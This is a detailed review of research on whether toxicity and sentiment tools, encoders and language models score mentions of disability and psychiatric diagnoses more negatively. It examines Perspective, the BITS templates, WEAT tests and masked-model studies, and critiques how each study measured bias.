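Hutchinson and colleagues describe three ways in which the shifts could cause harm, and they present all three as hypothetical scenarios:

- A forum removes comments with high toxicity scores automatically. People with disabilities write about disability more than others do, so they lose more of their comments. Other readers see the subject less often and may underestimate how common disability is.
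- Human moderators decide, but the scores determine the order in which they see comments. Writers who mention a disability then wait a longer or shorter time for approval, depending on whether the moderators start with the highest or the lowest scores.
- A website asks writers to reconsider a comment that readers might find toxic. Someone who has just described their own illness could take the request as an insult.

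Jigsaw offers a tool for human review, and the forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin that shows writers a message when they try to submit a toxic post. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note that Jigsaw discourages fully automatic removal. A small site without moderators may do it anyway. Hutchinson and colleagues didn't count removed comments, measure delays or interview writers, so the harm to people with a diagnosis remains a prediction.

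The expected harm depends on the cutoff, as Hutchinson and colleagues noted in the 2019 version of the paper. At a cutoff of 0.5, a site would flag both example sentences about mental illness and neither of those about deaf people. At 0.7, it would flag none of them. A small average shift can still matter for comments near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, a rise of 0.02 is enough to flag a comment that would otherwise have scored 0.69, but not one that would have scored 0.10.

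### Perspective since the test

These scores date from 2020, and "I am a person with mental illness" may no longer score 0.62. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing a list of changes, and retraining could change scores substantially. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent.

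Jigsaw also tested later versions for bias by swapping identity terms in toxic and harmless sentences. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites the English results, between 0.96 and 1.0 for every term, as evidence of unbiased scoring. But these results measure only how reliably toxic sentences score above harmless ones that contain the same term. A diagnosis term could add 0.2 to the scores of all sentences containing it, the kind of shift Hutchinson and colleagues were looking for, without changing their order or the near-perfect results.

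Independent retests have not settled the matter. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues included Perspective in their 2024 tests, but had too few sentences about disability to draw a conclusion from their substitution test. They did find that "disabled" and "mentally" were among the words that led the five services to mistake harmless texts for hate speech. Perspective made this mistake less often than the others. In one set of subtle, partly machine-written texts, it wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless ones but missed 75 percent of the hateful ones. By then, Perspective may have been more likely to miss a sentence like "People with depression are dangerous" than to flag a harmless self-description.

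In 2023, Venkit and colleagues reported that five clinical terms shifted the scores from Google's sentiment service by an average of −0.04. The 2020 paper found the same average for recommended phrases, although its sentences and most of its terms were different. Venkit and colleagues did not test Perspective. They used two open toxicity classifiers trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and clinical terms raised those classifiers' scores by 0.01.

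In early December 2026, Perspective is still running but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February. Discourse users have been discussing general language models as a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so researchers will still be able to compare existing comments that mention a diagnosis with those that don't, but they won't be able to change a word in a sentence and get a new score from Perspective.

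## The 2023 test of clinical terms in six scoring tools

Hutchinson and colleagues tested two services from one company, and only a few of their phrases included a diagnosis. In 2023, Venkit and colleagues ran six tools on the same sentences and listed clinical terms, including "depression" and "attention deficit disorder", separately. This is the most direct published test of whether such terms lower a score by themselves.

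Four of the six tools rate sentiment: VADER, Google's commercial service, TextBlob (a free Python library) and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The other two are versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier. One was trained on Wikipedia comments and the other on comments Jigsaw released for its 2019 competition on unintended bias.

### Word lists and templates

Venkit and colleagues compared four lists of five terms each.

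| List | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clinical terms | autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss, visual impairment |
| Everyday terms | autistic, physically handicapped, mentally handicapped, deaf, blind |
| Non-disability terms | neurotypical, enabled, non-disabled, visually enabled, allistic |
| Ordinary adjectives | good, new, great, big, high |

The clinical terms came from writing guidelines and an American public health agency's website, and the everyday terms came from a sample of 2,000 tweets. "Allistic" means not autistic. The ordinary adjectives are the five most common in English. Two of the five clinical terms, "hearing loss" and "visual impairment", name sensory conditions rather than mental or developmental ones.

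Venkit and colleagues put each term into ten sentence templates. Five are neutral, such as "I have a ___ friend" and "I am a ___ student". The other five, such as "My ___ friend made me feel ___", also have a blank for an emotional word, ranging from "delightful" to "disgusted". With 420 control sentences that mention no group, the full set has 1,920 sentences. They named it the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS) and published it for others to use.

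The blanks in the sentences suit adjectives, but the clinical terms are all nouns, which produces ungrammatical sentences such as "I have a depression friend". Venkit and colleagues edited the sentences by hand, presumably into forms such as "I have a friend with depression". If so, the clinical sentences also differ from the others in structure, and a classifier that reads whole sentences may respond to that difference as well as to the term.

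BITS also has a smaller share of neutral sentences than the even split of templates suggests. Each of the 20 terms can fill only five neutral sentences, which makes at most 100 in total unless the set contains duplicates. The other 1,400 or so sentences with a term must contain an emotional word, and most of the available words are unpleasant. This matters for VADER in particular, because a term moves its score less when the rest of the sentence is already negative. The average shift in BITS therefore probably understates how much a clinical term changes the score of a plain sentence like "I am a student with depression".

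### The three measures

Venkit and colleagues report three numbers for each tool:

- ScoreSense is the score shift averaged over the sentences.
- ScoreDev is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores as the terms change, averaged over the sentences. It shows how widely the scores spread, but not which terms lower them.
- LabelDist compares labels instead of scores. If A is the set of sentences that a tool labels positive without the term and B is the set it labels positive with the term, LabelDist is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The fraction divides the number of sentences in both sets by the number in at least one. For toxicity, the sets presumably contain the sentences labelled toxic.

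Suppose a tool scores "I am a student" at 0.10 and "They are parents of a child" at 0.20. Adding "depression" changes the scores to −0.30 and 0.10. The shifts are −0.40 and −0.10, so ScoreSense, their average, is −0.25. If every score above zero counts as positive, both sentences were positive at first and only the second still is, so LabelDist is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

### Uneven results for clinical terms

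The table gives the average score shifts in BITS. Negative numbers mean worse sentiment, and positive numbers from the two toxicity classifiers mean higher toxicity.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Ordinary adjectives | Non-disability terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
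| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT, Wikipedia version | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Toxic-BERT, Jigsaw 2019 version | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Pranav Venkit summed up the results in Penn State's *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*: "All of the public models we studied exhibited significant bias against disability." Each of the six tools showed a statistically significant shift for the clinical terms, the everyday terms or both. The clinical terms had a significant effect in only three tools: VADER, DistilBERT and Google. Only VADER and DistilBERT showed a significant shift for both sets of terms.

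Google's result is still weak. The clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04, but the ordinary adjectives ("good", "new", "great", "big" and "high") lowered it by 0.05, so there is little reason to attribute the clinical terms' effect to disability. The significance test compared each list with the control sentences but didn't compare the two lists with each other.

The clinical terms had no effect on TextBlob's scores. The average shift was zero and no labels changed, as one would expect if TextBlob had no rating for any of the words in them. The everyday terms did affect its scores. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" scored −0.50, whereas "My neighbour is a mentally handicapped person" scored only −0.10. The single rating for "blind" also has to cover other uses of the word, such as "blind rage" and "blind to the facts".

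Clinical terms raised the toxicity scores of sentences by 0.01 in both versions of Toxic-BERT, no more than words like "neurotypical" did. The everyday terms raised scores more. Hutchinson and colleagues had suggested that classifiers learn to link mental illness with toxicity from comments like those in Jigsaw's 2019 collection. The second version of Toxic-BERT was trained on that collection, yet the clinical terms barely raised its scores. But only one of the five clinical terms names a mental illness, and they did not include the phrase "mental illness", which had the worst effect on Perspective.

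DistilBERT takes context into account. Clinical terms lowered its score by 0.13, about twice as much as the non-disability terms did. Its ScoreDev was 0.89, close to the maximum of 1 for scores between −1 and 1, so it must have rated most sentences as either very positive or very negative. A sentence that goes from nearly 1 to nearly −1 loses about 2 points, so the average drop of 0.13 could come from only 6 or 7 sentences in every 100, while the other scores stay the same.

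### Which terms changed VADER's labels

The paper's text and table give different results for VADER's labels. According to the text, 47 percent of sentences went from positive to negative with the everyday terms. In the table, 0.47 is the LabelDist for the clinical terms, and the everyday terms have 0.17. The table is almost certainly right, because VADER's score fell five times as much for clinical terms as for everyday ones, and a larger fall should change more labels. TextBlob's LabelDist figures in the same table, 0.00 for clinical terms and 0.72 for everyday terms, also fit TextBlob's scores.

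LabelDist leaves out sentences that were never positive, and a sentence that becomes positive raises it as much as one that stops being positive. A LabelDist of 0.47 therefore does not mean that 47 percent of sentences turned negative. The measure can also be very high when few labels change. Suppose a classifier labels one sentence out of several hundred toxic without the terms, and ten with them, including the same one. LabelDist is then 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, although only nine labels changed. Something like this probably happened with Toxic-BERT, whose Wikipedia version had a LabelDist of 0.93 for clinical terms and an average score shift of 0.01.

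### The test on Reddit and Twitter posts

Venkit and colleagues also used real posts because templates are artificial. They collected 238 posts and 1,782 comments from a Reddit forum about disability, along with 13,454 tweets that contained "disability" or "disabled", all from July 2021 to July 2022. After removing discussions that barely concerned disability, they replaced those two words with terms from the four lists, which produced 4,201 sentences. The table shows average scores, not shifts in score.

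| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Ordinary adjectives | Non-disability terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| DistilBERT | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Google | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| TextBlob | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Toxic-BERT, Wikipedia version | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Toxic-BERT, Jigsaw 2019 version | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

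Venkit and colleagues tested whether low scores come from what people say about disability or from the terms themselves. They reasoned that if the conversations caused the low scores, the posts would score low whichever word the researchers inserted. Most tools instead gave near-neutral scores when the inserted word was an ordinary adjective or a non-disability term, so the researchers concluded that the tools had learned negative associations with the disability terms.

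The first half of this argument is sound for VADER and DistilBERT, whose scores clearly depended on the term. But swapping terms can also change a tweet's meaning and grammar. In a complaint about "disability benefits", replacing "disability" with "great" turns the complaint into praise, and replacing it with "depression" produces an unnatural phrase. DistilBERT's large gap, −0.44 against −0.08, may partly reflect such changes.

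The results otherwise match those from the templates. The two toxicity classifiers again responded mainly to the everyday terms, and their scores for clinical terms did not differ significantly from those for the control text. The gap between Google's scores for clinical terms and for ordinary adjectives was wider here than in BITS, at 0.06, so its reaction to clinical terms looks slightly more likely to be real.

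### From a lower score to stigma

Venkit and colleagues define disability bias as treating a person with a disability less favourably than someone without one in similar circumstances, and they count a lower score as such treatment. This is partly convincing when scores are used to make decisions. If a website ranks posts by sentiment, a student's post that mentions depression may appear below one that doesn't, and that student has reason to complain whatever caused the difference.

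However, the statistical test makes the stronger assumption that the contexts are equivalent, so its null hypothesis is that all four lists will get the same scores. But "They are parents of a child with depression" contains bad news and "They are parents of a great child" contains praise, so a tool that scored them equally would be a poor measure of tone. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a tool reacts to the words, as it should.

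They also call the bias explicit, and define explicit bias as the intentional association of stereotypes with a population. The tools have no intentions, and their scores give no evidence of a stereotype such as dangerousness. The BITS sentences supply the label, which is one of the components of stigma that Link and Phelan described, and the test measures none of the others.

Comparing the clinical terms with ordinary adjectives makes the gap look larger than it would with a neutral baseline, because VADER rates "great" as strongly positive. "High" may narrow the gap, because "I have a high friend" suggests drugs. The non-disability terms are closer in meaning to the clinical ones, but "I am an enabled student" is so odd that it is unclear what score it should get.

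No list includes a matched physical illness such as asthma or arthritis, so the BITS results don't show whether the effect is specific to the clinical terms. If "asthma" lowered VADER's score as much as those terms do, the effect would apply to illness in general. If it had a much smaller effect, stigma would remain a possible explanation.

The pooled averages don show the effect of each diagnosis term. VADER's average of −0.25 could result from "depression" lowering the score by 0.45 and the other four terms lowering it by 0.20 each, or from "depression" lowering it by only 0.05 and the others by 0.30 each. The second case is plausible because "loss", "deficit" and "disorder" are unpleasant words in any context and VADER rates words one at a time. Averaging could also hide a real effect in Google's results. A drop of 0.12 for "depression" and 0.02 for each of the others would average −0.04,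 and Hutchinson and colleagues' chart suggests that "a person with depression" lowered Google's score by more than "a person with ADHD" did.

One comparison in the paper's results counts against the idea that the tools share a bias. Autism, deafness or hearing loss, and blindness or visual impairment appear in both disability lists under different names. VADER lowered the score far more for the clinical list, while TextBlob's score changed only for the everyday one. If both tools were biased against autistic, deaf and blind people, one would expect both names for each condition to lower the score in both tools. The opposite patterns are easier to explain by which words each tool happens to rate as negative. The comparison is not decisive, because the everyday list also includes "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped", dated terms that many people find offensive. Without separate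 results for each term, nobody can tell how much these two contributed.

### The 2022 study and the figure of 86 percent

The same researchers had published a related study a year earlier. According to Penn State's *AI language models show bias against people with disabilities, study finds*, one model trained on Twitter data flipped the sentiment score from positive to negative 86 percent of the time "when a term related to a disability was used". The experiment was quite different from what this wording suggests, which is that a sentence turns negative once someone adds a word like "ADHD".

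Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, tested eleven word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers based on the company it keeps in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Because the lists are numerical, researchers can add and subtract them. The test had three steps:

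1. Take a common adjective, such as "good".
2. Add the numbers for a disability term, subtract those for a non-disability term, and look for the word whose numbers are closest to the result. In one embedding, "good" plus "disabled" minus "non-disabled" gave "bad".
3. Put the new word into a template such as "I met a ___ person" and score the sentence with VADER.

The 21 disability terms included "ADHD", "autism", "depressive disorder", "psychosis", "blindness", "epilepsy" and "dyslexia". The researchers deliberately kept all of them out of the sentences that VADER scored, to find associations that remain when nobody mentions a disability. In the example, VADER would have compared "I met a good person" with "I met a bad person".

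The figure of 86 percent matches the LabelDist of the smallest Twitter embedding, at 0.86. For that embedding, the average score shift was −0.01 and not statistically significant. Changes in both directions probably nearly cancelled out in the average, while LabelDist counted them all. Venkit and colleagues suggest instead that many weakly positive sentences became weakly negative, which would change labels without moving the average much. That is hard to reconcile with how VADER works. A short sentence whose one scored word has a mild rating of 1 scores 0.25, and changing the rating to −1 would lower the score by 0.50. If most sentences had changed this way, the average would have dropped sharply.

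Replacing one adjective with another will often change a label, so interpreting 0.86 requires the LabelDist for the non-disability terms, which the study doesn't report. Averaged over the eleven embeddings, sentences scored 0.09 lower after the disability calculation and 0.07 lower after the non-disability one, so most of the drop isn't specific to disability. The researchers' explanation is that people use words like "non-disabled" mainly in discussions of disability, so these words pick up the same associations. Another possibility is that both calculations move sentences away from positive starting words like "good".

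The study also had BERT and GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, complete sentences about people with and without a disability. BERT completed "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died". The researchers then removed the disability terms and scored the sentences with VADER. Disability terms lowered the average score by 0.06 for both models, and non-disability terms raised it by 0.01.

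The study breaks these results down by groups of three terms. The group with "Alzheimer's disease", "depressive disorder" and "psychosis" scored −0.21 with BERT and −0.22 with GPT-2. The group with "ADHD", "autism" and "mental handicapped" scored close to zero with both. The difference could reflect accurate content, since Alzheimer's disease is fatal and the illnesses in the first group can be devastating. It also fits stigma, because in the American survey that the National Academies cite, far more adults saw children with depression as dangerous than saw children with ADHD that way. Both explanations predict the same order, so the scores are not evidence for one over the other.

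### Language models as scorers

All the tools in the 2023 test are now old. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test using a large language model, although BITS is public and a current model could score 1,920 sentences quickly. Researchers have run three related tests, each of which covers part of the question.

The test most like the 2023 one is in *BTC-SAM*, by Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025). They used ChatGPT to write sentences about social groups and then to rewrite each sentence for another group. A tool failed a test case if its scores for any two versions of the sentence differed by more than 0.2. They tested 14 trained classifiers and three small language models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

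The classifiers failed 20.5 percent of the disability cases on average, ranging from 6.6 to 50.4 percent. Phi-3-mini failed 2.8 percent, Mistral 5.6 percent and the DeepSeek model 10.4 percent. Three of the classifiers are built on DistilBERT, and they failed 6.6, 21.6 and 29.2 percent. These differences come from how developers further trained each one, so the 2023 result for DistilBERT may apply only to the version that Venkit and colleagues used.

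The low rates for the language models are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about diagnosis terms. The only disability terms in the test were "blind", "deaf", "autistic" and "wheelchair user", and each sentence swapped one for another, so a model that marked down all four equally would pass every case. Some pairs also differed in more than the disability. In one, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones, so the adjective could explain a difference in score.

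Failure rates depended heavily on which sentences were used. On disability sentences from an older set written by crowdworkers, Phi-3-mini failed 23.3 percent of cases and Mistral 26.6 percent, several times their rates on the new set. The DeepSeek model failed less often on the older set, at 4.4 percent compared with 10.4 percent on the new one. A single percentage for a language model's bias would therefore mean little unless readers knew which sentences were tested.

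Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared larger models' ratings with those of disabled people. They collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rated each comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, as did 130 disabled people. More than half of the disabled participants in the wider study reported a psychological disorder, a category that included attention deficit.

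GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated toxicity significantly lower than the disabled participants did. But when asked about ableism, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher ratings than the participants, particularly for the 25 comments that were not ableist. Some of those comments only described a personal experience, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition. Anyone who repeats the 2023 test with a language model will therefore have to decide whether to ask about tone, toxicity or prejudice, and the answers may conflict. Phutane and colleagues did not swap terms within a sentence, so their results can't show whether a diagnosis term alone raised a rating.

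Whether a text is flagged also depends on the model. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), language models decided whether to flag about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, including harmless statements that mention a social group. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items across the benchmarks, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6 percent. Llama and Mistral flagged a harmless comment in which the writer disclosed something personal. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54 percent of the harmful items, let through a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. Models could make the same errors with depression, by flagging "I have depression and a garden" or missing "People with depression are dangerous."

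Hu gives no separate figures for diagnosis terms, but the results suggest that a substitution test can mislead if it records only labels. Llama-3.1-8B flags so many harmless texts that adding "depression" could seldom change its decision. The test would show almost no effect of the term, even though the model would flag most of what people with depression write.

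## Associations with diagnoses inside encoder models

The tests so far send sentences to a tool and record the scores it returns. Many trained classifiers use an encoder model, and researchers can inspect the numbers inside that model directly. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups did this to find out whether the numbers for diagnosis terms are close to those for words about danger, disease or dishonesty. If they are, a classifier that uses the encoder could start with that association before it is trained on any labelled comments.

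### How an encoder represents a word

Older word embeddings, such as those in Venkit and colleagues' 2022 study, store one fixed list of numbers for each word. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes the list as a point in a 300-dimensional space.

An encoder such as BERT represents each occurrence of a word with numbers calculated from its context, so "depression" gets different numbers in "my depression is back" and "the depression of the 1930s". BERT is called a masked language model because it is trained to predict words that have been hidden in sentences. The training text has no labels that define depression or mark it as unpleasant.

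The position of a diagnosis term in an encoder model's vector space reflects which words occur with it, but not always why. "Schizophrenia makes people violent" and "Schizophrenia rarely makes people violent" both place the diagnosis near "violent". An encoder can represent the two sentences differently, but a test that compares single words does not detect the difference.

### The word embedding association test

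*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the word embedding association test (WEAT), adapted from a psychology test that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

The WEAT uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. It is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each target word w gets a value:

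s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The test then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

In this invented example, X contains two mental illnesses and Y two physical ones. List A is "kind" and "honest", and list B is "cruel" and "dangerous".

| Target word | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | s |
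|---|---|---|---|
| depression | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| schizophrenia | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| asthma | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| arthritis | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The averages are −0.20 for the mental illnesses and −0.10 for the physical ones, and the standard deviation is 0.082, so d is −1.22. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, follow the usual convention that 0.8 is a large effect. They require at least eight words in each list, because with only two, one unusual word can determine the result. The example shows that a small gap in similarity, here 0.10, can produce a large d if the target words differ little from one another.

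The choice of Y matters as much as it does in a substitution test. If "garden" and "bicycle", with values of 0.10 and 0.00, replaced the physical illnesses, d would be −1.61 instead of −1.22. The new figure would include the unpleasantness of illness in general, whereas −1.22 reflects only how the mental illnesses differ from asthma and arthritis. One of the original tests compared mental with physical disease, but its attributes were words for "temporary" and "permanent", so it didn't measure associations with danger or blame.

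### Autism, honesty and the bank robber

Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, ran the WEAT on 11 encoders with terms for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and related conditions. They averaged the results across encoders and found generally strong associations with words for danger, disease and badness. Kim, Gonzalez Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, report that there were 16 tests and the average bias was particularly high for slurs, violence and obsessiveness.

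Some of these associations are accurate. Obsessions are part of the definition of OCD, so a model should connect the two. Schizophrenia is an illness, so its closeness to "disease" is also correct. Autism is a harder case, because many autistic people don't regard it as a disease, though much of the writing about it is medical. Whether an association is appropriate also depends on the encoder's purpose. Most of the 11 encoders belong to families that developers train for tasks like search and paraphrase matching, and a search for "autism" should find medical pages.

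Associations with slurs and violence more plausibly reflect stigma. But a slur for autistic people is close in meaning to "autistic" by definition, and an encoder can learn that similarity without learning a negative view of autistic people. The association with violence could come from texts that repeat the stereotype or texts that reject it.

The result for honesty is the hardest to explain as accurate content. On average, the encoders associated words for autism negatively with words for honesty, although honesty is widely considered a common strength of autistic people. No symptom of autism makes a person dishonest. If the encoders had learned only the facts, the association should have been positive, or near zero if the training texts rarely mentioned the subject.

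Even so, it doesn't follow that the encoders contain something like the belief that autistic people lie. Psychologists have written a good deal about whether autistic children can deceive others, and a true sentence such as "autistic children find it hard to lie" could strengthen the association with dishonesty by putting "autistic" near "lie". Or the words for autism may be close to unpleasant words in general, which would put them further from almost any virtue. Running the honesty test with "asthma" would help. If asthma also had a negative association with honesty, the cause would be medical language rather than anything about autism.

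Brandsen and colleagues also compared whole sentences. Many statements about a disability, including "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy", had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber". The test measures closeness to negative language, not moral judgment. A sentence about a diagnosis resembles other sentences about symptoms and suffering, while one about a bank robber may resemble the plot of a film. "I have asthma" would be a more useful control, since it has the same form and also names an illness. The result still matters for anyone who uses such an encoder to sort personal statements by tone, because people who disclose a diagnosis could be ranked below someone who claims to be a criminal.

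*Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, a 2025 study, tested associations with employability and found much less bias. It used embeddings to complete eleven analogies, and only one had a biased word as its first answer: "healthy" is to "employable" as "depression" is to "unemployable". Some others had a biased word in second, third or fourth place, but lower-ranked answers are weak evidence, because the method also gives "Ronaldo" as its second answer to what Tokyo is the capital of. The one biased first answer is also ambiguous, since "healthy" and "depression" are near-opposites and "unemployable" is the opposite of "employable".

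### BERT's suggestions for a missing word

A masked language model can also fill in a blank, so researchers can examine the words it predicts instead of measuring distances. In the 2020 paper on Google's services, Hutchinson and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "A person with depression is ___" and "My sibling with ADHD is ___" and took its ten most likely words. They then put each word into "A person is ___" and scored that sentence with Google's sentiment service. The second sentence doesn't contain the diagnosis term, so the term can't lower the score directly.

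| Phrases in the sentence | Share of suggestions with a negative score |
|---|---|
| mobility, such as "a wheelchair user" | 0.35 |
| "a blind person" | 0.29 |
| "a person with a disability" | 0.20 |
| four mental-health phrases | 0.19 |
| "a person without a disability" | 0.18 |
| dyslexia and ADHD | 0.14 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that BERT links disability with negative words. Its figures support this for mobility and sight but not for mental health, where the share of negative words is only one percentage point higher than for "a person without a disability". BERT completed only seven sentences containing that phrase, with ten suggestions for each, so one more negative word would change the phrase's share by more than a point. The share for dyslexia and ADHD was lower than for "a person without a disability".

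BERT's suggestions included "punished" for 29 percent of the sentences about disability, and "forbidden" and "cursed" for about 9 percent each. "Dangerous" and "suicidal" also appeared. The published lists combine all the disabilities, so they don't show which diagnosis led to which word. Google's service also scored "registered" as negative, so some of the count of negative words comes from the scorer and not from BERT.

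### Ninety-three stigmatised groups

*Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models* (Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan, 2023) tested for something closer to discrimination than the descriptions elicited by Hutchinson and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank sentences. It adapted the Social Distance Scale, a questionnaire on how willing people are to have someone as a neighbour, colleague, tenant or babysitter. One prompt was "It is ___ for me to rent a room to someone who has depression."

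Mei and colleagues used a list of 93 stigmatised conditions that psychologists had compiled in 2018. It includes depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, each in a symptomatic and a remitted form, and it counts autism as a disability. ADHD isn't on it. For comparison, they chose 29 conditions that carry no stigma. Six masked language models then completed the prompts, and the researchers sorted the 445 different words the models produced into positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant. Their measure is the share of negative words, weighted by probability, after removing the irrelevant ones. If a model gave "hard" a probability of 0.3, "easy" 0.1 and "normal" 0.1, the share would be 0.6.

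On average, the share was 0.21 higher for the stigmatised conditions than for the others. The difference ranged from 0.10 in DistilBERT to 0.28 in RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT. The share was above 0.5 for 78 of the 93 stigmatised conditions and for only one of the others, "skinny".

A reluctance to rent someone a room is much closer to stigma than a low valence for the word "depression". In Link and Phelan's terms, the prompts concern separation and discrimination. But the comparison group makes the numbers hard to interpret. It contains "beautiful", "wealthy" and "have a doctoral degree", while the stigmatised list contains "sex offender" and "drug dealing". "Healthy" is the only counterpart to the diseases, and the mental illnesses have none. A gap of 0.21 between such lists doesn't show how the models' outputs for depression compare with those for an illness of similar burden.

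Comparing the 93 conditions with each other would be better. Depression, for example, could be compared with type 2 diabetes or breast cancer, which are both on the list. The list also includes remitted forms of conditions. If a model still filled the blank with negative words for someone whose depression had gone, current symptoms could not justify the reluctance, and stigma would become a more plausible explanation.

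Mei and colleagues also ran four finished sentiment classifiers on sentences such as "They are people who have depression." All four rated "They are people" as positive or neutral. At least three rated the sentence as negative for 69 of the 93 stigmatised conditions and 3 of the 29 others. They found that mental illness, disease, disability and education were among the categories most likely to get a negative label.

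Two of the classifiers could only label "They are people who have depression" positive or negative, and many human readers with the same choice would pick negative. That explanation doesn't apply to the other two, which had a neutral label but still labelled most of the stigmatised conditions negative. It also doesn't fit "They are people who are completely deaf", which all four rated negative, since many deaf people don't see deafness as a misfortune. But all four also gave a negative label to sentences with "Caucasian", which Mei and colleagues had listed as free of stigma, so the classifiers hadn't simply learned which groups American society looks down on.

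### What Lin and colleagues' effect sizes measure

*Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* (Lin, Njoo et al., 2022) measures the difference in how strongly models associate mental illness with women and with men. The researchers gave models sentences such as "___ has depression", with eleven mental illnesses in turn, and added up the probabilities of female and male words in the blank. RoBERTa gave female words 32 percent and male words 19 percent. The effect size for this gap, which is its size relative to the variation in the probabilities, is 1.6, and the paper reports effect sizes as large as 1.9. A reader could easily mistake these for the strength of stigma against people with a diagnosis, but a model that treated everyone with schizophrenia as dangerous, regardless of gender, would get an effect size of zero.

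As a matched comparison, the study also tested physical illnesses such as diabetes and influenza. The gap between female and male words was 4 percentage points for these, compared with 13 for mental illnesses, so RoBERTa associates mental illness in particular with women. This association could again be accurate, because more women than men receive a mental health diagnosis. However, Lin and colleagues point out that men are less likely to seek help, so the diagnoses themselves may partly reflect stigma.

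A second experiment used prompts adapted from a stigma questionnaire, such as "I would feel aggravated by a ___ who has schizophrenia." In the prompts about anger, MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained further on Reddit posts about mental health, gave female words a probability of 25 percent and male words 14 percent. But it also gave female words a higher probability in the prompts about offering help, 10 percent compared with 4. A general tendency to rate female words as more likely could explain part of both results.

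Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models*, reversed these prompts to test associations with diagnoses. They filled in the person and left the illness blank, as in "I would feel aggravated by a man who has ___", then compared the probabilities of mental and physical illnesses. MentalRoBERTa gave mental illnesses higher probabilities for every dimension of stigma except avoidance. This is weaker evidence of stigma than it seems, because a model trained on forums about depression and anxiety will probably give those words high probabilities in almost any sentence about illness. MentalRoBERTa also gave mental illnesses higher probabilities in the prompts about help.

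Mina and colleagues' other model, trained on Spanish medical texts, is more informative because its results were mixed. Mental illnesses scored higher in prompts about avoidance, blame, forced treatment and segregation, while physical illnesses scored higher for anger and dangerousness. The American survey of attitudes to children with depression would lead one to expect dangerousness to be associated with mental illness instead. Mina and colleagues also searched the models' training texts, or similar ones, for the source of the associations. They acknowledge that they could not separate attitudes to an illness from attitudes to the people who have it.

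### Whether associations predict a finished tool's scores

Researchers call an association inside an encoder "intrinsic bias" and unfair results in an application "extrinsic bias". Mei and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two (r = 0.79) across 122 conditions. When the masked language models produced negative words for a condition, the classifiers also tended to give it negative labels.

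This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares an average over six models with an average over four classifiers, and Mei and colleagues say it doesn't show that bias passes from any particular model to the classifier built from it. The correlation is also partly due to how different the lists are. "Wealthy" and "sex offender" will be far apart on almost any measure of tone, and pairs like these raise r even if the measures disagree about depression, diabetes and schizophrenia. A correlation among the illnesses alone would be better evidence about diagnosis terms.

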